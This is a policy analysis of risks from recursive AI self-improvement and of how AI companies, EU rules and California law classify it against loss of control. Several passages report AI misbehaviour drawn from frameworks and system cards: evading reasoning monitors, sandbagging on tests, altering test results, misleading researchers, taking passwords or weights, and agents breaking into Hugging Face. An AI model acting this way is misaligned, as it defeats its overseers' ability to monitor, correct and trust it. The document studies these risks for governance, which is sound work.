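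To turn a lead in software into political power, a company would probably begin by keeping its best models to itself. Apollo Research warns that an "internal intelligence explosion" could give a company economic and political power without outsiders noticing. The company's abilities might eventually rival those of a sovereign state, but without democratic checks.

Automating research would also reduce internal scrutiny. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that fewer people would be involved, so there would be fewer whistleblowers. A scheme that once needed several hundred researchers to cooperate might need only a few executives.

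The executives could then use their models against the institutions that might stop them. Chan and colleagues give the example of persuasion targeted at important decision-makers. They argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

The last step is to make the new power permanent. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and tax collectors, who can refuse to cooperate. Chan and colleagues, citing *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) among other work, note that automating the main functions of the state would reduce the human support a ruler needs. A model that reliably does what its operators ask is good protection against loss of control, but it also makes this step easier, because it would do the work of an official who might have resigned in protest.

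Power could become extremely concentrated without a sudden coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, describes this as a small elite controlling the world's political and economic decisions in practice. She thinks it could result from gradual change or a deliberate seizure. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* also allows for a country or laboratory building its lead gradually.

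Sienicki and Sienicki object that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. They ask for an explanation of how the influence becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. Secrecy and the loss of human cooperation partly explain why correction might fail. Whether the influence becomes harmful depends on what the leaders want, which nobody can predict from a growth model.

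The lead might not last either. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition between a leader and a follower under many different assumptions and finds two stable patterns. In one, technology spreads, the leader struggles to expand quickly, and the follower catches up. In the other, feedback passes a critical level and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. Such dominance can also arise without recursive self-improvement, because a leader's customers generate training data and its profits pay for infrastructure that rivals can't afford.

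A coup attempt would also be dangerous because the AI system carrying it out might not really be obedient. One reader in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* thinks an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it. The same reader remarks that if the AI took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment would seem to be working.

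### Weapons that arrive before the defences

Faster AI research could also help people who don't want political power. Once a model is good enough to help design a pathogen, someone with bad intentions might get access to it as a customer, a thief or a disgruntled employee. This could lead to an epidemic even if the AI had no aims of its own. The speed of research affects whether defences are ready by then.

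*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem "adaptation lag", meaning that safety measures and governance fall behind rapidly changing abilities. Chan and colleagues explain why speeding up attack and defence equally may still change the balance between them. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

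A hypothetical example shows the effect. Suppose a dangerous design tool is 36 months of research away, and the defence against it needs 6 months of research followed by 18 months of manufacturing and distribution. If work on both begins today, the defence is ready after 24 months, a year before the threat. If AI makes all the research four times as fast, the threat arrives after 9 months. The defence then needs 1.5 months of research but still 18 months of manufacturing and distribution, so it is ready after 19.5 months, 10.5 months too late. The defenders lose their head start even though their research has sped up as much as everyone else's.

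Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital and could keep pace with each other. But Anthropic's experience suggests that slow patching could hold defence back. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough. Thousands of organisations may have to install each update, and an attacker needs only one computer that is still unpatched.

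Governments may also learn of a new ability too late to prepare. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the American and British government institutes that tested AI had no way to track what developers' internal models could do.

A stolen model would be a bigger problem if it could improve itself, because the thief could use it to build better models without hiring a team of researchers. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold for this danger. AI crosses it if it can rapidly reach catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, with the help of only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills and less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run. By "catastrophic" they mean able to disrupt important government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They call the mechanisms speculative and say that AI may never cross the threshold.

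They also note that the spread of AI could strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. The first two dangers are hard to tackle together because sharing the best models widely would make it harder for one company to dominate but would also give more people the means to make weapons.

### Rivals who fear each other's lead

A state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government that expects to be helpless in two years has a reason to act now, either by speeding up its own research and testing less, or by attacking the leader's data centres. It might do so even if the leader has no hostile plans or the supposed intelligence explosion is about to stall.

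Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, A and B, who could be companies or countries. Each player chooses whether to start a project. A project brings a benefit of 1 only to the player who starts it, but does an expected damage of *r* to both players. In the basic version, the damage from two projects adds up. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

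| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2*r*, 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r*, −*r* |
| A holds back | −*r*, 1 − *r* | 0, 0 |

Suppose *r* = 3/4. If B starts, A gets −1/2 by starting too and −3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. A does better by starting in both cases, and so does B. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both start and get −1/2 each when they could have had 0 each by holding back.

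The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the level of risk, *r*, is between 1/2 and 1. Starting a project changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts whenever *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, so when *r* is above 1/2 both are worse off than if neither had started. At *r* = 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. At *r* = 3/2, even a completely selfish player does better by not starting.

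Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second project adds no risk because either all such projects end in disaster or none do. He compares this to two tenants who share a house and both like candles. If the builders used the wrong materials, a single candle will burn the house down. A tenant living there alone would never take the risk, but if the neighbour has already lit a candle, the tenant may as well enjoy one too.

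| Damage *r* | Damage adds up | A second project adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither has a reason to start | Each should do what the other does |

The bottom-right game is a Stag Hunt, where the best outcome requires coordination. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start, but if both start, neither gains by stopping alone. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two columns. He finds it strange that both candles would end up lit, since the default is to light none. He suggests that habit might explain it, if the tenants were used to tiny candles and one day the shop had only huge ones.

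The basic game leaves out the fear of a rival's lead. Conitzer notes that the other player's project could have a negative value rather than zero, and that this doesn't affect his argument. It doesn't change whether starting pays, but it leaves both players worse off if both start. Suppose each player's project is worth 1 to that player and −1 to the rival, and *r* is only 1/4. If both start, each gets 1 − 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so the game in the top row, which looked harmless, becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Obedient AI would presumably make *r* small, but rivalry could still trap both players in a race that neither wanted.

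Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a compatible result with a more detailed game between two states. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and vary the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled AI and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The pressure to race is strongest when the two states are almost level. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when losing control would do more harm. A reliable way to control AI would therefore remove one of the main reasons for rivals to hold back, though it would also make the race less likely to end in loss of control.

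Nuclear deterrence may not be a good guide to the AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives as long as its enemy waits too. If we ignore the fixed cost of attacking, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (1 − π) × *D* ÷ π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy and *D* is the damage if the strike fails. With *D* = 100, the prize must exceed 100 if π is 50%, and 900 if π is 10%. A strike is therefore less attractive when war would be more destructive or the enemy is better able to retaliate. In the AI race, by contrast, the paper finds that one player's waiting does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the disaster doesn't deter anyone. This argument assumes that the other player is already racing, and it is much less persuasive if that player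 might still agree not to.

The conclusions from these games depend on the payoffs, which nobody has measured. The players' statements about their own preferences are some evidence. Anthropic wrote in June that the incentive to break a pause quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. That sounds like a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the company also expects that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, as a player in a Stag Hunt would.

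### Bottlenecks outside the laboratory

Anthropic doubts that even full recursive self-improvement would immediately change how factories work, societies organise themselves or markets function. Amdahl's law applies outside the laboratory too, so the steps that AI can't speed up limit the pace of the whole process. More intelligence can't make an election happen before the date a constitution sets, for example. Chan and colleagues add that experiments, supply chains for specialised materials, and regulation could hold back new technology even if AI were superhuman in general. Anthropic still expects large benefits to arrive quickly in some fields, and robotics to follow soon after.

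These bottlenecks would make some of the dangers less sudden. A country can't turn better software into a fleet of drones without factories, and a would-be poisoner still needs a laboratory. But many of the slow processes protect people. Vaccination campaigns, court cases and elections take months or years, while persuading an official or breaking into a network can take days. In the vaccine example, the defence was late because manufacturing and distribution took 18 months.

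If a lead in research takes two years to become a military advantage, diplomats have that time to reach an agreement, but a frightened rival government might also attack while it could still succeed.

Anthropic's point therefore gives good reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would transform everyday life within weeks. It is less reassuring about power and security, because harm there can begin quickly in digital systems, while the remedy may depend on slower parts of the world. Anthropic itself warns that AI could be used for mass surveillance and personalised manipulation even while people still direct research.

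### Whether these harms already have a heading

Someone could accept all three dangers and still see no need to list self-improvement as a separate risk. On this view, self-improvement multiplies risks already on the list, and a separate entry would count the same victims twice. An epidemic belongs under biological weapons, a break-in under cyberattacks and a war under conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) places biological and cyber risks under misuse, and concentration of power under "systemic" risks. It describes race dynamics as an amplifier of every other risk. Self-improvement appears under misalignment, because rapid jumps in ability could outpace people's ability to understand or control AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, also has a heading for the centralisation of power.

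As a point about counting, the objection is correct, especially for outpaced defences, where the harm always comes from a biological or cyber attack.

One reply is that none of these headings covers the pace of AI progress. A biosecurity team and a cyber team could both test models on schedule and still be unprepared if research sped up between tests, so both need the same forecast of how fast AI will improve. Tom Davidson told Transformer that it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging. This is a good argument for making someone responsible for measuring the pace, but not for counting it as a further harm.

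A stronger reply is that a company can gain power through research without doing anything a misuse test would detect. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another or just give the user more of it. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3% when the loser was a whole society. They refused only 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power and nobody would lose any.

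A request to make a training run cheaper looks more like the last kind. It takes nothing from anyone at the time, and a developer's own staff routinely make such requests. Thousands of them could add up to a decisive lead even if there were no single request that a model ought to refuse. *PowerBench* doesn't test this directly, since its requests are single messages about things like wealth, rank and legal standing rather than AI research. But it does show that a model is likely to offer little resistance if power grows in steps that look harmless.

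A risk category for concentrated power could cover this danger, but only if the people responsible for that category monitor AI research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of three large AI companies selling data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Someone watching for that kind of case could easily miss a company whose power came from an unreleased model.

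All three dangers would remain even if people completely solved loss of control, so a list that treats self-improvement only as a cause of loss of control is incomplete. The case for adding them is weaker if the list already covers all other risks. Outpaced defences would then only make those other risks worse. Concentration of power is a harm in its own right, but RAND's results suggest naming the entry after the power, since self-improvement is just one way to get it. A pre-emptive attack is the most distinctive of the three, because fear of self-improvement could start a war before the AI had done anything. It also has the least evidence, which comes from games with assumed payoffs.

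## How AI companies classify the two risks

OpenAI classifies the two risks in two different ways. Its Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's own rules for severe risks, has a category for self-improvement but none for loss of control. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, has a category for loss of control and treats self-improvement as one of the causes. OpenAI wrote and uses both frameworks, so the difference can't simply be a disagreement about how dangerous self-improvement is.

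### How OpenAI separated self-improvement from autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, had a single category called "model autonomy", which covered a model's ability to improve AI, to act for a long time without direction, and to survive and copy itself. Version 2, published in April 2025, split the category. Self-improvement became a "tracked" category, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI measures tracked abilities before major releases and prepares safeguards for set levels of each. The other two abilities became "research" categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track.

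OpenAI gave three reasons for separating self-improvement from autonomy and replication. It considers self-improvement a distinct risk, that of a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities, which would be hard to track and could have severe and unpredictable consequences. It also uses different tests for self-improvement. And it thought nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how autonomy and replication would lead to severe harm.

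The decision rests on the five conditions that a tracked risk has to meet, which version 2 defines more exactly than the short labels suggest:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
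- **Net new:** nobody could cause it at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

Self-improvement fits the first condition awkwardly. The condition requires an identifiable path to a severe harm, but OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because its consequences are hard to predict. The most definite path OpenAI gives involves people losing control of the AI. Loss of control seems to meet the last three conditions at least as well as self-improvement does. It does worse on the first two, because OpenAI had less detailed accounts of how it would happen and because it is harder to test for.

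Version 2 divides loss of control among four of its five research categories: long-range autonomy, replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. (The fifth category is nuclear and radiological weapons.) OpenAI's planned responses to long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only once a model has reached a high level in a tracked category. For example, if a model that is very good at hacking also turns out to deceive its overseers, OpenAI might require proof that its safeguards would withstand the deception.

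OpenAI defines replication to exclude anything a model does with abilities from a tracked category. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it means an agent that escapes by hacking belongs mainly under cybersecurity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would have belonged there too. OpenAI acknowledges the overlap in its cybersecurity entry, where it warns that a model able to act for long periods and get past sandboxes or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk.

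### What the self-improvement thresholds require

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for self-improvement.

| Level | What the model can do | Danger that OpenAI names | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Self-improvement may be starting to accelerate | Meet its "High" standard of security |
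| Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | New abilities and risks could appear too fast for current oversight, including risks to human control of the AI | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |

OpenAI's High level for self-improvement is an early warning. OpenAI says only that acceleration may be beginning at that level and that it will need to have made progress on safety research and security by then. For biological weapons and cybersecurity, it ties the same level to particular harms, such as more frequent terrorist attacks with known pathogens.

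*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by ailabwatch, also points out that reaching High in self-improvement triggers only security controls. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs both security controls and safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI can use it widely inside the company. It is odd that the stricter rule applies to cybersecurity, because OpenAI introduces self-improvement as a challenge to human control, and a model doing AI research would do most of that work inside the company. Long-range autonomy, a research category, might fill part of the gap, since it could lead OpenAI to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at High or above.

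OpenAI has done more than the table requires. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was its first public model to reach High for self-improvement. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the model's system card at length, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of models in training and testing. According to the card, a model could alter test results, write unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment, which could weaken the safety measures of later models if nobody noticed. A research agent might also obtain passwords or model weights that it wasn't supposed to have. Both kinds of behavior are ways of losing control, although the card puts them under self-improvement.

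OpenAI's Critical level is meant to capture recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. But neither of the level's two indicators tests for full automation, because either could be met while people still chose the problems or made the design decisions.

### The framework that lists loss of control

The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, has four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last category covers loss of control in the usual sense, as well as conduct by a model acting on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

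OpenAI writes that loss of control may arise from misalignment, deception or self-improvement. It lists self-improvement twice, the second time as "autonomous self-improvement", without explaining the difference. It then sets out three tiers, based on how autonomous a model is, how well it can deceive, and whether it might act without permission.

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes well-defined tasks with many steps, but deceives only in narrow cases where someone has strongly prompted it to.
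- **Tier 2:** it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert, and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control.

None of the tiers mentions the speed of AI research. Suppose a model makes research at OpenAI five times as fast for several months, but is honest and easy to switch off. It would reach the Critical level for self-improvement, and the Preparedness Framework would require a halt. Under the governance framework, its skill would fit the upper tiers but its honesty wouldn't, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would place such a model. A model that is mediocre at AI research but excellent at hiding what it does could never reach a self-improvement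 threshold, but the upper tiers focus on that kind of stealth.

OpenAI calls the tiers for loss of control exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement", so it seems to regard self-improvement as the better understood part of the category, even though the tiers don't measure self-improvement directly.

The two frameworks also differ in the size of the harms they cover and in when they apply. The governance framework counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal deployment only when a model might get around oversight. An unreleased model that sped up research without evading oversight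 could fall outside it, so the Preparedness Framework matters more for that risk.

### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August

In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Preparedness Framework needed another revision. Most of the framework dated back to 2023, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and rapid progress in internal research as the reasons. The company wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework and covers training as well as deployment.

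The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by late November. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) argues that a developer should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and says the company is still working on a framework to codify such practices. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) still uses the three tracked categories of version 2.

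In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but Astra reached that level in cybersecurity before it had done so. What happened next is the best available guide to what would follow a Critical rating for self-improvement, because version 2 prescribes a halt in the same terms for both categories.

On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the level. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training continued on computers that already met new security requirements. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released the model in September. This partial halt lasted weeks because a halt applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges adequate. That may be reasonable for hacking, where the company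 could isolate its training systems from the internet, but an equivalent safeguard isn't obvious for a model whose danger is that research is moving too fast.

### Objections to the fivefold threshold

In May 2026, a critic of version 2 had already argued that the Critical level for self-improvement would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, a developer moving at five times the 2024 pace would make 30 months' worth of progress before the rule took effect. It would make even more if the pace had risen gradually, and nothing suggests that the pace would stop rising at five times. With a threshold of twice the 2024 pace and the same waiting period, the rule would take effect after 12 months' worth of progress.

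OpenAI's other indicator, the superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give earlier warning. The critic thought it would also come late, because the model would already be better at research than the best people. The High level comes sooner, but it requires only better security.

The fivefold pace is also hard to measure. OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. But OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to tell whether two such steps are the same size. Even one of the better-studied trends is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. With errors that large, OpenAI and an outside reviewer could look at the same models and disagree in good faith about whether the pace was three or five times that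 of 2024.

The critic's third complaint was that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outside organisations tested the earlier model GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber abilities but not for self-improvement. The same seems true of GPT-6.2. thezvi describes outside tests in biology and cybersecurity, then lists five tests of self-improvement without naming an outside evaluator. These include finding the cause of failed OpenAI experiments and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. thezvi doesn't think the tests give a great picture by themselves, but considers them good enough when combined with staff's experience of using the model.

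The proposed remedy was to halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. A good researcher needs roughly that long to produce a paper that a leading conference would accept. This rule would be easier to state and harder for a company to bend, but the time horizon would also be hard to measure. METR's tasks were already too short to measure Claude Mythos Preview properly, and testing for a two-month limit would require a large set of much longer tasks.

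Another objection is that Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in a category if a competitor releases or develops a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Version 2 requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

These conditions might be easy to meet for a weapon. If a rival's public model already gives anyone instructions for a pathogen, refusing the same request protects people less. The conditions are probably much harder to meet for self-improvement. A rival would probably keep its research agents internal, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm what they can do. A second self-improving project could also go wrong in its own way, unless all such projects end well or badly together, as in the candle example.

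OpenAI does not appear to have answered these objections directly. Version 2 partly answers the objection about self-certification by providing for outside evaluation, but only when OpenAI considers deeper testing warranted and such testing is "available and feasible". The rewrite would be the natural place to settle the matter.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had made a similar split six months before OpenAI. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally treated a model's ability to survive and replicate as a threshold for stronger protections. The October 2024 version made this ability a checkpoint, which required only further testing, and added a threshold for AI research instead.

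By 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was the ability to bring about two years of progress, at the average pace from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to tighten security and make a case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals. Research ability therefore triggered the requirements, and much of the protection they called for was against loss of control.

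The 2026 version of the policy separates the two more fully. One threshold covers AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. These fields include AI research, robotics and weapons development. Another threshold, for "high-stakes sabotage", covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue goals and hide what they are doing. Anthropic assesses both in its public risk reports.

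Anthropic has counted a doubling of pace as a dramatic acceleration, while OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold increase. The two companies use different baselines, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a company whose pace had doubled since 2024, as METR estimates Anthropic's roughly has, would be near Anthropic's threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives AI research its own section, with two "critical capability levels" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the first when people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The second level calls for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

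Google DeepMind classifies loss of control under misalignment, where it has exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". The levels are based on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. The company's first response is to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically, and it expects to need something better once models can evade this monitoring.

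Google DeepMind treats the two sections as connected. In its 2025 update, it says that a model at the research levels could be dangerous both through misuse and by acting without direction, and it extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

### Companies that list one danger or neither

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, divided its August 2025 framework into malicious use and loss of control. It had no separate category for self-improvement. For loss of control it relied largely on a test of honesty called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true. xAI's standard for deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two. That is easy to check, but a model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and pass, and the test reveals little about whether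 anyone could shut the model down.

NAVER, the South Korean internet company, also named loss of control and misuse as risks in its 2024 framework. It planned to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. The sixfold condition would trigger an evaluation after rapid progress from any cause, so it serves a little of the purpose of other companies' self-improvement thresholds.

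Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not recursive self-improvement or loss of control. It required Meta to stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical risk level and couldn't be made safer. The framework that replaced it in 2026 adds loss of control.

| Company and document | How it lists the two dangers | What triggers action | What follows |
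|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Separate; self-improvement tracked, autonomy and replication only researched | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for each researcher; then a superhuman research agent or a fivefold pace | Security controls; then a halt until safeguards exist |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Merged; self-improvement is a source of loss of control | Autonomy, deception and unsanctioned action | No deployment unless OpenAI reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level |
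| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | Separate | Automated or dramatically accelerated research; opportunities for high-stakes sabotage | Assessment and safeguards in a public risk report |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025, amended 2026) | Separate, with an acknowledged overlap | Accelerated or automated AI research; stealth and awareness of its situation | Tighter security and safety reviews; monitoring of reasoning |
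| xAI (2025) | Loss of control only | Dishonesty in half or more of test cases | The model fails the standard for deployment |
| Meta (2025) | Neither; its 2026 successor adds loss of control | Cyber, chemical or biological abilities | No release, or a stop to development |
| NAVER (2024) | Loss of control only | Tests every three months or after a sixfold gain in performance | Limits on deployment |

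Amazon's approach only partly fits the table's second column because its entry for automated AI research describes self-improvement mainly as amplifying biological, chemical and cyber risks.

### Why the lists differ

Legal duties explain most of the difference between OpenAI's two documents. OpenAI designed the governance framework to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European rules, and the framework's categories follow those in the rules. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI was free to choose that framework's categories, and it included self-improvement.

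Ease of measurement seems to have had a large part in that choice. OpenAI describes tracked categories as areas where it has mature evaluations. A developer can give a model a training program and time how much faster it makes the program run. There is no equally simple way to find out whether a model would resist being shut down, especially if it can tell that it is in a test. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some biology tests as tests and held back, though the evidence is indirect. If a model can do that in biology, it can presumably do it in tests of autonomy, where the ability to mislead testers is part of what they are trying to measure. (It could also hide how good it is at research, but staff who use the model every day would have a reasonable chance of noticing.)

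OpenAI's framework separates the two risks, but the company also describes self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control. In September 2026 it warned that, without sufficient safeguards, recursive self-improvement could advance AI faster than people can understand or supervise and cause them to lose practical control over its development, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It also wrote that whether to proceed must depend partly on "our ability to preserve human control".

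The formal conditions for listing a risk don't settle the question either. Meta's 2025 framework required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable, and Meta listed neither danger. Two months later, OpenAI set five conditions based partly on Meta's framework. It added measurability, which should have shortened its list, but still included self-improvement. The companies must have differed on how plausible the danger was or how soon it might arrive.

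Of the companies' classifications, the one in Anthropic's 2026 policy most clearly reflects a view of the harm. The policy ties automated research to international security and the balance of power. On this view, self-improvement could cause harm even while every model obeys its operators, so a company with this view would have reason to keep the self-improvement entry even if it had solved loss of control. OpenAI's version 2 has no comparable statement about power, so its entry depends much more on whether people could keep up with the pace.

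## How laws, governments and expert reports classify them

Most lawmakers name loss of control as a danger but do not list self-improvement separately. The European and Californian rules behind OpenAI's governance framework both follow this pattern. Chinese officials write about self-improvement more directly than American or European lawmakers do, but mainly as a reason why AI is hard to govern. The closest thing to a separate category is in a Chinese laboratory's list of tests, which includes "uncontrolled AI research and development" alongside hacking.

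### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of such risks. It has separate items for control problems, weapons, hacking, and models copying themselves or "training other models", so it comes close to listing loss of control and recursive self-improvement as separate risks. A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties.

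A developer can meet its duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code voluntary in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. According to CSET, developers who sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same four.

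The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk of people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its list of possible causes includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, self-improvement, and models that create or improve other AI on their own. Automated research also appears in an appendix on the sources of systemic risk, as one of the abilities that might contribute to any such risk, along with hacking, evading oversight and long-term planning.

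The two mentions raise different questions for a developer. Under loss of control, it has to ask whether AI-run research could leave people unable to steer or stop a model. The appendix also covers cases where people stay in charge, such as when faster research makes a model good at designing pathogens sooner than anyone expected.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must also look beyond the four named risks and consider threats to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. A company whose obedient research agents were giving it overwhelming power could record that danger as one of these threats. But because the four named risks don't include it, whether it gets recorded depends largely on the company's willingness to report itself as the source of the danger.

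Signatories go through this process for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the EU's AI Office must receive a safety report before a model goes on the market, which may be months after the model began doing research inside the company. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, but no deadline applies to a sudden rise in the pace of research.

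### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also called SB 53, defines its dangers by the damage they do. An analysis for the California Assembly sets out the definition of "catastrophic risk". A frontier model must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

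1. given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
3. evaded the control of its developer or user

The third item is the law's version of loss of control, and it is narrower than the European one. If a company lets agents run its research, and over two years its staff stop checking the agents' work, people may well have lost control even though no model has evaded anything. The words "single incident" also exclude most gradual losses of control, since the harm from them may never happen on a particular day. But a court can apply California's definition, because it is much easier to count deaths and dollars than to decide whether people can still "reliably direct" a model.

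Self-improvement doesn't appear in the definition. A series of AI systems, each designing the next, would create a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if one of the three kinds of conduct became a foreseeable way to cause harm on that scale.

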